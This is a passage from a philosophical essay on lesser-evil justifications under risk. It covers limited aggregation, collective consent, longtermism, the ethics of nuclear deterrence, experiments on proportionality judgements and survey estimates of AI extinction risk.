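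With this test, limited aggregation gives a sensible answer at the dam. Most people would say you may refuse to take a 1% risk of death to save a stranger, so the town residents' claims are relevant and together amount to 100 deaths against the valley's 20. The answer changes when the risk is very small. Curran imagines a man who sees a child choking across the road. The man ought to cross, even though there is a tiny chance that a car will hit him. By the same test, a one-in-a-million risk of death is irrelevant to a certain death, however many people face that risk.

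Francis argues that a small risk of death should always be relevant when weighed against a certain death. Suppose you can either save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will be killed. Removing the risk saves 800 lives on average, so Francis thinks the New Yorkers' claims should count and prevail.

Curran objects to a similar proposal, under which we decide which claims are relevant before discounting them for probability. A new flight path might save many passengers time while giving an island's only inhabitant a minute chance of being killed by a falling plane. Under the proposal, we would compare inconvenience with death, ignoring the probability, so we would treat the inconvenience as irrelevant and forbid the flight path. This is a serious problem for a general rule, but someone could agree with Francis about deaths and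 still weigh convenience against minute risks.

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that risk shows there can be no adequate version of limited aggregation. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, presents the argument through three cases, in which N is an enormous number:

1. You can cure one person's headache, but doing so gives someone else a one-in-N chance of death. People take such chances whenever they drive to buy aspirin for somebody, so you may cure it.
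2. You can cure N headaches, but doing so will certainly kill one person chosen at random from N others. On limited aggregation, you may not.
3. You walk down a corridor with N buttons. Each one cures a headache and gives another person one ticket in a lottery with N tickets. At the end someone draws a ticket, and its holder dies.

Pressing any single button seems just like curing the headache in the first case, so you may press each of them. But pressing all of them has the same result as the second case, where the cure was forbidden.

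Wu replies that the mistake is to assume that a series of choices is permissible if each choice in it is. That assumption also fails where no lives are at stake. Suppose you like coffee and tea in such different ways that an extra dollar would not settle the choice between them. On Monday you may choose tea over coffee with a dollar, and on Tuesday coffee over tea with a dollar. You end up with both drinks and no money, when you could have had both and two dollars.

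This is a good defence of limited aggregation as a theory, but it leaves a practical difficulty. A regulator who approves thousands of small risks for minor benefits is like the person walking down the corridor. On Wu's account, the regulator can't justify the series on the grounds that each approval was permissible, so she has to judge the approvals together. At some point she may have to refuse a product no more dangerous than the one she approved the day before.

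### Asking for consent

Asking people for their consent could avoid having to work out what complaints they would have, but it is difficult when a risk affects many people at once. Doctors need a patient's informed consent, and a patient who refuses an operation does not usually prevent anyone else from having one. A flood, a power station or a change to the climate, however, affects everyone nearby. Häggström reports Sven Ove Hansson's dilemma about extending informed consent to large projects. If every affected person has a veto, hardly any such project can go ahead, but anything less than a veto is not informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out.

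Even a very popular project would rarely survive a universal veto. If each of 10,000 residents were 99.9% likely to agree, and they decided independently, the chance of unanimous agreement would be

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. Vetoes can also contradict each other. At the overflowing dam, a valley resident would veto opening the gates and a town resident would veto keeping them shut. A veto protects people only when the option of doing nothing is safe for everyone.

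One substitute is collective authorisation, in which the people affected decide together. *Numbers without aggregation* (2023) uses voting to explain why rescuers should usually save the larger of two groups. Each person has a claim to a say in the decision because each has something at stake. Rescuers respect those claims by doing what the people affected would choose if they all had an equal vote.

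Majority voting is a plausible way to decide whom to rescue, but it is dangerous when the majority can vote to kill the minority. If everyone at the dam voted selfishly, the town would win by 10,000 votes to 20, even if the chance of a burst were 0.1%. Opening the gates would then drown 20 people to prevent 10 expected deaths. A majority vote can therefore be worse for the valley than counting expected deaths.

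A vote has much more authority when the voters share the risk. If the whole district had chosen a rule for emergencies years earlier, before anyone knew who would live in the valley, each voter would have had reason to support opening the gates at a 1% chance of a burst. The 20 who later drowned would have had no grounds to complain that their neighbours had made a rule that put only others at risk. But people who moved to the valley later, or were children at the time of the vote, never agreed to the rule.

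Collective authorisation therefore needs more than a majority. Everyone exposed to the danger should have a vote and understand what they are voting on, and there should be a limit on what the majority may impose on the rest. These conditions are hard to meet even within one district, and much harder when a danger crosses borders, as it would with advanced AI, for which Häggström demands democratic consent. If the danger also extends to future generations, some of the people exposed cannot vote at all.

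### People who do not exist yet

Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. On a person-affecting view, the difference between peace and the first war is therefore by far the larger. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because only the second ends human history.

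On person-affecting views, harms other than death can still matter. People alive now may suffer as they die, and may lose projects that matter to them only because others will continue them. But if everyone freely chose not to have children and was content with that, the resulting extinction would involve little or nothing bad on these views. Nick Bostrom likewise leaves out unborn generations when he weighs advanced AI from a person-affecting perspective.

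On an impersonal view, the future generations that extinction would prevent can outweigh everything else. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then means an expected loss of ten billion lives, compared with 8,000 if only people now alive are counted.

In the earlier case, all of humanity lives downstream of the dam except the 20 people in the side valley. On a person-affecting view with the tenfold margin, the operator may open the gates if the chance of a burst exceeds about 1 in 40 million. If each future life counts as much as a present one, a chance of 1 in 50 trillion is enough. Acting on chances that small also raises the problem of fanaticism.

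It is hard to accept that a life that never begins counts as much as a death in a lesser-evil justification. Hardly anyone would think it permissible to drown 20 people so that 201 extra people could be born. A more plausible impersonal view is that the end of humanity is a great loss beyond the deaths it involves, but that lives that never begin provide a weaker justification for killing people than the same number of deaths would.

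Contractualists have difficulty counting this loss, because people who never exist can't complain. Even people who will exist may owe their existence to the policy that harms them, since different policies lead different people to meet and have children. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, sets it aside and assumes that future people have the same kinds of complaints as people alive now, and that our choices don't change how many of them there will be. She argues that their complaints would usually still be too weak to support longtermism, the view that we should often do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the far future.

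*Longtermism and aggregation* illustrates the argument with a donor who can pay either for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or for research into AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and the research would halve that chance. This would save 50 lives on average, but it would lower each person's risk of death by only 1 in 2 million. On an ex ante view, each person's complaint against not funding the research is therefore far weaker than a dying patient's complaint against not being treated.

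Judging by outcomes does not strengthen the case for the research much either. If the 100 million risks were independent, the donor could reasonably expect the research to save about 50 people, and could tell the patients so. But the catastrophe would kill either everyone or no one, so the research will almost certainly save no one. Curran therefore discounts each of the 100 million complaints by 99.99995%, and argues that complaints this small are irrelevant when weighed against a certain death and may not be added together.

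The obvious objection is that the same reasoning would stop governments from preparing for disasters. Curran considers a city of ten million people beneath a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. Protecting the city would save 5,000 lives on average, but her argument seems to require spending the money on a single dying patient in another city instead.

She replies that governments can justify a programme of such projects because the programme will probably save lives eventually, even if each project alone probably won't. If each project had a 0.05% chance of preventing a disaster, it would take about 4,600 independent projects to have a 90% chance of preventing at least one. At the research donor's odds, it would take about 4.6 million. She points out that some protections, such as earthquake-resistant buildings, work reliably when a disaster comes, so the chance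 that they will save someone grows over time. She thinks the far future is harder because we can't reliably control what happens.

These replies justify some disaster planning, but the case for protecting one city then depends on how many other cities the government also protects. Curran concedes that contractualists would still have to choose a certain rescue over a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives, unless they allowed some adding up across people. In the later article, she suggests that there may be no moral theory that both forbids letting someone die to spare others an inconvenience and permits us to guard against catastrophes.

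Her argument depends on the act changing each person's chances only slightly, so it does not apply to every catastrophic risk. Suppose a project would give everyone alive a 10% chance of dying but certainly save one dying patient. On a strict ex ante view, the patient has the strongest complaint, so the project should go ahead. On limited aggregation, a 10% risk of death is surely relevant when compared with certain death, so the complaints of eight billion people can be added together and the project is wrong.

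## Nuclear deterrence as an earlier case

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union practiced it during the Cold War, exposing almost everyone alive to a risk of nuclear war without their consent. Defenders of the policy said it prevented something worse. Deterrence may make war or conquest less likely, but it makes any nuclear war that occurs far more destructive. It also relies on a threat to kill millions of civilians, which most philosophers in the debate thought it would be wrong to carry out.

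Governments could not remove the danger by making nuclear weapons almost impossible to use, because an enemy will be deterred only if there is some prospect of their use. But weapons that are too easy to use could lead to terrible wrongs. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2023) calls this the usability paradox in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*.

### Choosing between two disasters

In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), the philosopher Gregory Kavka considers a superpower choosing between "minimum deterrence" and giving up its nuclear weapons whatever its rival does. He leaves the superpowers' actual policies out of the comparison because he thinks minimum deterrence is far better than them. He describes deterrence as carrying a smaller risk of a graver disaster (nuclear war), and disarmament as carrying a greater risk of a lesser one (domination by the rival).

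Kavka thought neither of the usual rules suited this choice. Comparing expected harms requires reliable figures, which nobody had. Maximin would recommend disarmament however likely domination might be, because domination is less bad than nuclear war. He instead proposed the disaster avoidance principle, under which we should choose the option that makes disaster least likely when we have no reliable figures for how likely or how bad the potential disasters are. We still need to know which disaster is more likely. On his account that is domination, so a superpower may keep its deterrent.

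Some algebra shows how this rule differs from counting expected harm. Let w be the chance of nuclear war under deterrence and d the chance of domination after disarmament, and let W and D be how bad each would be. To keep things simple, suppose each option risks only one of the disasters. Kavka's principle favours deterrence whenever

d > w

while expected harm favours it only when

d × D > w × W, or W/D < d/w

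If the chance of war is 2% and the chance of domination is 20%, Kavka's principle favors deterrence. Minimizing expected harm favors it only if nuclear war would be less than ten times as bad as domination.

The principle is therefore most plausible when the two disasters are of roughly similar size. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan (1985) asks how anyone could compare the lives of one group of people with the liberty and independence of another. But if a nuclear war might end humanity, someone with an impersonal view could be confident that W/D was far greater than ten without knowing its exact value. McMahan (1986) prioritized making the very bad outcome less likely, and concluded that the United States should disarm unilaterally. Kavka also wanted to reduce the chance of disaster, but he and McMahan disagreed about which chance mattered most.

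Douglas Lackey also defended unilateral nuclear disarmament, partly by comparing expected consequences. He argued that a war in which both sides fired their missiles would be much worse than a nuclear attack on a disarmed country. Disarmament could therefore reduce expected deaths even if it made an attack somewhat more likely. According to James Sterba, Lackey compared disarmament with two strategies for keeping the weapons, which he called victory and détente. Even if disarmament is better than both, it may not be better than Kavka's minimum deterrence. Lackey's conclusion also depends on how much more likely an attack would become, and there was no direct evidence of that because no superpower had ever disarmed.

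### Intending what one must not do

Even if deterrence has the better consequences, it seems to require an immoral intention. Kavka first described this problem in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He defined a "special deterrent situation" as one in which a defender correctly and reasonably believes four things:

- To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack, she probably has to intend to retaliate against innocent people.
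- That intention would very likely prevent the attack.
- The harms and probabilities strongly favour having the intention.
- If the attack happened anyway, she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

A country that has just been destroyed may fit this description. Retaliating would punish the leaders responsible and stop them from dominating the world after the war. It would also kill millions of people who had no part in the attack, and perhaps spread enough fallout and dust to end the human race. Yet if the country had not intended to retaliate, its enemy might have attacked sooner.

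Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts the "wrongful intentions principle", which says it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. He argued from a cautious form of threshold deontology, which he applied only where enormous harm is at stake, people would otherwise suffer serious injustice, and the act itself carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Someone who thinks killing innocent people is always wrong could accept this view, unless they also think it is always wrong to risk killing them.

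The intention to retaliate is unusual because its main purpose is to ensure that nobody has to carry it out. Kavka calls its influence on the enemy an "autonomous effect" because it does not depend on the intended act happening. An ordinary murderer's intention has no such benefit. Sterba objected that a robber who says "your money or your life" also hopes not to shoot, and his threat is still wrong. Kavka replied that the threat might be permissible if the victim had stolen the money and the robber needed it for an operation to save his child's life. Kavka seems right about the threat, but it is less clear that the robber may really intend to shoot, and many people would prefer him to bluff.

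Anthony Kenny and David Gauthier reject Kavka's conclusion in opposite ways. Kenny, who wrote *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), kept the wrongful intentions principle. Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) describes this position as holding that threatening to use nuclear weapons is impermissible because using them is. Gauthier kept a matching principle about rationality and concluded that if it is rational to intend to retaliate, it is also rational to retaliate. Kavka answers Gauthier with a thought experiment in which you are offered a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You are paid in the morning. By the afternoon, you have nothing to gain from drinking it and a strong reason not to, though you had an excellent reason to form the intention.

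This is persuasive against Gauthier, but it also raises a difficulty for Kavka. If you know you will have no reason to drink the toxin, you may be unable to intend to drink it. Similarly, a rational and morally good leader could not simply decide to intend a massacre. Kavka accepts that the leader might have to corrupt herself first, or hand control to a vengeful person or an automatic device.

Gerald Dworkin used two imaginary devices to explain what is wrong with the intention. One sends half of all incoming missiles back where they came from. The other can send them anywhere, and its owner aims it at enemy cities to deter an attack. Both might kill the same number of civilians, since the enemy's missiles may be based near cities. But only the second owner puts civilians at risk as a means of deterrence. In Quinn's terms, he is a direct agent, because his threat works by involving the civilians.

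Kavka replied that people may sometimes shift a danger onto others. For example, someone trapped in a room with dynamite may throw it out of the window, even though it might injure passers-by. The example does not answer Dworkin, because the person with the dynamite does not use the passers-by and would be just as safe if the street were empty, whereas deterrence depends on holding a city's civilians hostage. Kavka's stronger argument is that the civilians are unlikely to be harmed. On a view like Quinn's, that could justify using them only if the benefit were large enough.

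### Deterrence without the intention

Real governments may not have needed to intend a massacre. Some strategists thought the mere existence of the weapons would deter an enemy, whatever anyone planned to do with them. If they were right, leaders could postpone deciding whether to retaliate, or plan to strike only military and economic targets far from cities.

Kavka doubted that either policy would be clearly better. An enemy could protect its bases from a restrained retaliation by moving them into cities. If a weaker threat made war more likely, it might increase the danger to the civilians it was meant to spare. Even if leaders had not decided whether to retaliate, their state might still have a collective intention to do so. Kavka thought a state had such an intention if it had the weapons, plans for using them and a command system that would probably carry out those plans.

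More accurate weapons have made the restrained policy easier to imagine. Sagan (2023), in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, contrasts the early Polaris missile, which could land far enough from its target to kill many thousands of civilians, with an accurate modern American bomb that can explode with a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's force. He says strategists still need to debate whether such weapons improve deterrence. Precision makes it easier to satisfy the double-effect conditions about intention and means, but a limited strike could still be disproportionate because it might start a general war.

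### The bishops' conditional acceptance

The most influential religious discussion of these questions in the United States was the National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *The Challenge of Peace* (1983). The bishops adopted this pastoral letter by 238 votes to 9, according to the United States Catholic Conference's official summary.

American officials had assured the bishops that they did not target Soviet civilians as such, but the bishops thought this was not enough. The American war plan included about 60 military targets in Moscow alone, and attacking them would have killed civilians on much the same scale as a deliberate attack on the city's population. Even if every death were a side effect, the number could be disproportionate. The bishops therefore treated proportionality as a separate limit on military plans, one that applied even if a government did not intend to kill civilians.

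They also denied that anyone may intend to kill innocent people to deter a nuclear war. Yet they did not ask the United States to disarm unilaterally, and gave deterrence what they called "a strictly conditioned moral acceptance". In *The Harvest of Justice Is Sown in Peace*, excerpted by the USCCB, they restated the conditions ten years later:

- Deterrence may be used only to prevent other countries from using nuclear weapons.
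- Its goal must be a sufficient force, not superiority.
- It must be a step towards progressive disarmament.

This was partly a judgement about the lesser evil. In an earlier statement, quoted in Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*, the bishops were willing to tolerate possession of nuclear weapons as the lesser of two evils while negotiations made progress. But tolerating someone else's wrong is different from doing wrong oneself, and Americans were being asked to support their own country's nuclear threat.

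Kavka thought the bishops accepted three claims that could not all be true: nuclear retaliation is wrong, deterrence is permissible, and it is wrong to intend what it is wrong to do. He found the inconsistency understandable in a document that had to respect Catholic tradition, follow the popes' limited acceptance of deterrence and satisfy many bishops. The three claims would be consistent if a country could deter without intending to retaliate wrongly. But the bishops would then have needed to show that the United States did so, and they themselves had doubts about its plans.

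Under these conditions, the verdict can also change when policy changes. The bishops reported that by 1993 some people thought cuts in nuclear arsenals had kept the 1983 judgement valid. Others thought the end of the Soviet threat, and the nuclear powers' reluctance to eliminate their weapons, were reasons to abandon it. Russia has since broken the condition about purpose especially clearly. *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) points out that Russia has used nuclear threats to support its invasion of Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, and to keep NATO from intervening.

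### Rejecting the threat whatever the balance

John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez rejected conditional acceptance in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argued that Western deterrence included threats to destroy Soviet cities, and that these threats were not a bluff. A government may have private doubts, but as public policy it asks officials to be ready to carry out the threat and citizens to support it. Anyone who makes or supports the threat in earnest therefore intends, conditionally, to kill innocent people. They held that intending this is always wrong, and concluded that Western governments must give up the deterrent at once, even if the Soviet Union kept its own.

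They did not claim that disarmament would have better results, and they accepted that it might lead to Soviet domination. They believed that no calculation could show either policy to be the lesser evil, because they thought the goods at stake were incommensurable. Their argument is simpler than the bishops' because it does not depend on how negotiations are going. But it requires people to accept a possible catastrophe in order to avoid intending a killing that may never happen.

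McMahan had criticised arguments of this kind two years earlier. He agreed that real deterrence could not be a bluff, since officers who might have to fire the missiles must be willing to obey. But he objected that such arguments give too much weight to intention. If intending to use nuclear weapons is wrong but not absolutely forbidden, good enough consequences could justify it. If it is absolutely forbidden, McMahan argued, successful deterrence must be just as wrong as using the weapons, which he found absurd. He thought the bishops could not really believe that, because they had conditionally accepted deterrence and would never have conditionally accepted burning cities.

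The charge against the bishops does not apply to Finnis, Boyle and Grisez, because they did call for immediate disarmament. They could also say that two acts may both be forbidden without exception even though one is far graver. McMahan accepts that using the weapons would be more evil than threatening to use them, but insists that the two would be equally wrong. That conclusion may be less damaging than he thinks.

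His examples are harder to answer. In one, two countries called Sinceria and Incertia face the same nuclear enemy. Sinceria's leaders intend to retaliate. Incertia's leaders have read the argument against wrongful intentions, so they have avoided making a decision, but they might retaliate under pressure. The enemy senses their hesitation and is more likely to attack them. With some invented numbers:

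| | Chance of attack | Chance of retaliation if attacked | Overall chance of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinceria | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Incertia | 10% | 50% | 5% |

Incertia is over five times as likely to commit the massacre, but the argument from intention condemns only Sinceria.

In McMahan's other example, a leader is certain she will never use her weapons, and only she can release them. She can save millions of people, without any risk of retaliation, by pretending that she would use them. Her officers must believe the threat and be willing to fire, so the policy still involves wrongful intentions, but McMahan thinks the leader has a duty to bluff.

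McMahan suggested replacing the rule about intention with a principle that it is wrong, other things being equal, to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, or to support a policy that carries this risk. Citizens who support deterrence risk having their government commit mass murder in their name. This objection applies to both Sinceria and Incertia, and it grows stronger as the risk grows. He did not think it was absolute, so sufficiently bad consequences of disarmament could override it. The objection therefore brings back the question of probabilities that Finnis, Boyle and Grisez had avoided.

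### The popes after 1983

The bishops' position followed John Paul II, who told the United Nations in 1982 that deterrence could still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament. In 2017 Pope Francis went further and condemned both the threat to use nuclear weapons and their possession, and in Hiroshima in November 2019 he called possession immoral. His successor, Leo XIV, continued this criticism in August 2025, on the eightieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, when he called security based on the threat of mutual destruction illusory.

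The change need not mean that the earlier popes and bishops had the wrong principles. In the statement that Crisis Magazine quotes, the American bishops had said that if hope for negotiations disappeared, the Church would almost certainly have to move to "uncompromising condemnation of both use and possession". Someone who thinks the nuclear powers have stopped disarming could reach Francis's conclusion from the bishops' own conditions. In 2017, Francis also mentioned the risk of accidental detonation, which comes from having the weapons at all, whatever their owners intend. His position therefore overlaps with that of Finnis, Boyle and Grisez without clearly relying on the same argument.

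### Probabilities and principles

Weiner (2023) takes from Benoît Pelopidas the possibility that some Cold War crises ended safely through luck. If they did, the long absence of nuclear war supports deterrence less than it might seem to. She argues that accounts of the period's accidents and misunderstandings encourage people to see that absence as support for deterrence, because they suggest that safeguards and cool heads will always prevent disaster.

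The absence of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, or later Russia, is only weak evidence that the annual risk was very low. Both sides have had nuclear weapons for 77 years, since the first Soviet test in 1949. The chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would have been about 93% if the annual risk had been 0.1%, and about 46% if it had been 1%. This outcome is only about twice as likely on the lower estimate as on the higher one. But if these risks continued for another century, the chance of war would be about 10% on the lower estimate and 63% on the higher one. As *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* points out, even a very low annual risk makes catastrophe nearly certain over enough years if the risk never falls.

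Better evidence would have resolved some of the disagreements. If everyone had known that disarmament would not invite an attack or domination, Kavka would have had no reason to prefer deterrence. Lackey thought deterrence could be justified only if it was nearly certain to work, so much of his case against it would have disappeared if everyone had known that it was. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez would have rejected deterrence even then. Better estimates of the risk could not have settled their disagreement with Kavka, which was about whether a good enough result can justify a wrongful intention.

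Better estimates might not have resolved the disagreement between Kavka and McMahan, although both were willing to consider consequences. Someone could agree with Kavka that domination was more likely than nuclear war but less bad, and still agree with McMahan that preventing the war was the first priority. To choose between their positions, a government would have to decide how much extra risk of conquest it should accept to make human extinction less likely.

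## How reliably people make proportionality judgements

A government that weighs a risk of conquest against a risk of extinction depends on the judgement of its officials and advisers. Researchers have tested such judgement mainly on a smaller question, how many civilian deaths are permissible in an attack on a military target. Experiments can show whether people who know the subject give similar answers, respond to relevant facts and ignore irrelevant ones, but they can't show that an answer is correct.

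### How many civilians an attack may kill

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) applied these checks to 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American adults with no special knowledge.

Every participant read about two possible attacks in the same war. Country B has invaded country A without justification, and after two weeks of serious losses, A has a chance to bomb a military target. In one scenario the target is B's military headquarters, whose destruction would have considerable strategic value. In the other it is a fairly small air base, one of B's three, whose destruction would only reduce air attacks in the area. Both targets are close to crowded neighbourhoods, and the opportunity will probably be gone tomorrow. The researchers stipulated that no less harmful method would work, so only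 proportionality was in doubt.

Participants who accepted the target as legitimate then had four options. They could allow the attack only if it endangered no civilians, allow it despite almost any number of civilian deaths, name a maximum number of deaths, or say that they had no reasoned answer.

The academics and officers seemed to understand the principle. Most of them avoided the two extreme answers, and on average they allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the base. The lay people divided fairly evenly between no deaths, any number and a specific limit, and they did not reliably allow more deaths for the more valuable target. But the experts who named a number disagreed widely, as Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, report:

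| Maximum civilian deaths | Academics | Officers | Lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, median | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Headquarters, middle half of answers | 50–500 | 30–200 | 10–100 |
| Air base, median | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base, middle half of answers | 15–100 | 20–100 | 12–100 |

For the headquarters, the top of the academics' middle range was ten times the bottom, and about half of their answers lay outside that range. The officers' mean was 11,448 deaths and their median was 50, a gap that a single answer of one million would produce. Only a minority of the sample (66 academics, 99 officers and 196 lay people) named a limit for the headquarters, and they may not be typical of the rest.

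Nationality made a difference to the answers, while combat experience and academic field made little. American academics and officers set higher limits than the others and disagreed more among themselves. Statman and colleagues measured disagreement by dividing the width of the middle half of the answers by the median, and treated any result above 1 as too much disagreement. Academics from outside the United States came closest to meeting this standard, scoring 1.15 for the headquarters, compared with 5.43 for American officers.

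The researchers also varied details that should not matter. They told some participants that the attack would kill about 30 civilians, told some that it had already happened, and changed the order of the two targets. The effects were weak, and they are a much less serious problem than the spread of answers. Academics set higher limits when they read about the headquarters first, and lay people tended to allow more deaths when the attack was in the past, but neither result was significant at the usual 5% level. The figure of 30 had no statistically reliable effect, and the officers showed no sign of bias. Statman and colleagues still conclude that the academics were about as open to bias as the lay people, but that conclusion seems stronger than their data support.

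Some of that spread may reflect different factual assumptions rather than moral disagreement. In a reply to the study, the legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer points out that participants could also have differed in how much military advantage they expected from each attack. They were not told how many lives destroying the headquarters would save. Suppose two academics both require the lives saved to be ten times the lives taken. If one expects the attack to save 500 people and the other 5,000, they will accept up to 50 and 500 deaths respectively, which are the two ends of the academics' middle range.

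The experiment cannot separate these two sources of disagreement, but a commander faces both at once. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan says the missing element is a coefficient for converting military value into permitted deaths, and that "Nobody can actually say what this number should be". He and his colleagues had hoped that experts would supply it. Ellis's complaint that nobody can explain where a threshold should fall is therefore a practical problem too.

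### The reasonable military commander

The law does not specify the number either. A committee at the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, faced this problem when it reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, which killed about 500 civilians. The committee thought some cases were easy. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. For the cases in between, the committee suggested weighing military advantage against harm to civilians as a "reasonable military commander" would.

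The committee thought that, even under this standard, a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give military advantage and civilian injuries the same relative values. It also thought commanders with different training, combat experience or national histories would sometimes disagree in close cases. But it expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

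The experiment supports the committee's doubts about close cases. Among the officers who named a limit, at least a quarter would have allowed an attack on the headquarters that was expected to kill 150 civilians, and at least half would have forbidden it. A court could therefore find reasonable commanders to testify for either side. The experiment also suggests that national background matters more than combat experience, and that academics are not always stricter than officers, since their median limit for the headquarters was more than twice the officers'.

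The standard also leaves room for disagreement about the facts. In *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, Henderson asks whether commanders should count "reverberating effects", meaning harms that they expect to appear only in the long term. If an attack cuts off a city's electricity, later deaths in its hospitals could exceed those from the explosion. Two commanders with the same values could then reach different verdicts because one counted harms over a shorter period.

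### Other people's lives and other people's risks

Governments also answer to the public, whose judgements about the largest harms look worse than the officers'. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran. Participants read a mock news article, which The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* summarises. In the story, the United States imposes severe sanctions after catching Iran breaking the nuclear agreement, and Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 military personnel. The United States can then invade, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or launch a nuclear strike on civilians to force Iran to surrender.

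About 60% of participants approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to save 20,000 soldiers. Sagan told The Harvard Crimson (2017) that approval was still almost 60% when the strike would kill two million, although the number of civilians killed for each soldier saved had risen from 5 to 100. A lesser-evil justification could not support either strike, because even someone who required only that the strike save as many people as it killed could accept at most 20,000 civilian deaths.

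Many of these participants were probably not trying to choose the lesser evil. Stanford News (2017) reports that support was higher among Republicans, older people and those who approved of the death penalty for murder. War on the Rocks quotes some participants who blamed Iranians in general for celebrating the September 11 attacks or called them vermin. People who reason this way treat a whole population as liable to be killed, which no account of liability discussed here would allow. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how well people weigh harms when they try to, but stronger evidence that public approval does not show that a policy is proportionate.

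Experiments about strangers remove the influence of national hatred, and people still depart from expected harm. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, asked 1,019 people online about a man called Harry. In half of the scenarios, Harry can save two people from certain death, but only by raising the risk that four bystanders will die by 25 percentage points. That adds one expected death, whatever the bystanders' risk was at the start. Participants rated from −5 to 5 how confident they were that Harry should go ahead:

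| Bystanders' risk of death | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Rises from 0% to 25% | 1.55 |
| Rises from 25% to 50% | 1.19 |
| Rises from 50% to 75% | 0.89 |
| Rises from 75% to 100% | −0.55 |

In the other scenarios, Harry would be certain to kill one bystander in reducing the risk to a group of eight by 25 percentage points. Whether the group's risk fell from 100% to 75% or from 25% to zero made no significant difference to people's judgements. These judgements seem to depend on the final probability of harm, but not on the final probability of rescue.

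A second study, with 329 people, also varied the size of the increase. Participants supported the plan when the bystanders' final risk was 50% (mean 1.27) and opposed it when the final risk was 100% (mean −1.18). Whether Harry had added 25 or 50 percentage points made no significant difference, although adding 50 doubled the expected deaths he caused. The pattern was the same among the 71% who correctly recalled both the starting and final risks, so inattention does not explain it.

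People gave some weight to the size of an increase. In a third study, they preferred raising the risk from 95% to 100% over raising it from 0% to 95%. They were about equally opposed to raising the risk from 0% to 75%, which adds three expected deaths, and to raising it from 75% to 100%, which adds one. People's judgements departed further from expected value when Ryazanov and colleagues asked them to compare such increases side by side.

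One can defend this response because raising a risk to 100% takes away the victims' last chance of survival, but that cannot explain why ratings also fell between 25% and 75%. The pattern is awkward for policymakers because people may tolerate a large new danger to a previously safe group but object to a small addition to a danger that is already high.

*Beyond Killing One to Save Five* (Ryazanov, 2020) reports seven further studies in which judgements responded to both the ratio of lives saved to lives lost and the probabilities, so the results above don't show that ordinary moral judgement is random. The judgements fitted threshold deontology better than pure consequentialism or a deontology without exceptions. But people don't seem to apply their threshold to a simple sum of expected deaths.

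### How likely AI is to cause extinction

Even someone with consistent values would need to estimate the probability of catastrophe to apply them to advanced AI, and informed people disagree about that probability more than the officers did about civilian deaths. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament on threats to humanity, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put it at 0.38%. Someone willing to accept a 2% risk, a figure the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has given for himself, would go ahead on the superforecasters' estimate but stop on the experts'.

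The wording of the question can also change the estimate. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One group estimated how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. A separate group estimated how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI was to cause such an outcome, and their median answer was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause this outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. The second question may have seemed more alarming because it described a mechanism.

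AI systems have become far more capable since both rounds, so the rounds are better evidence of how much informed people can disagree than of the danger today.

More discussion does not necessarily reduce the disagreement. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, and had them examine each other's arguments for weeks. At the end, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20% in the worried group and 0.1% among the sceptics. These estimates differ by a factor of about 200, so whom to believe would often matter more than which moral multiplier to use. Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong, but they cannot get repeated feedback of this kind about human extinction.

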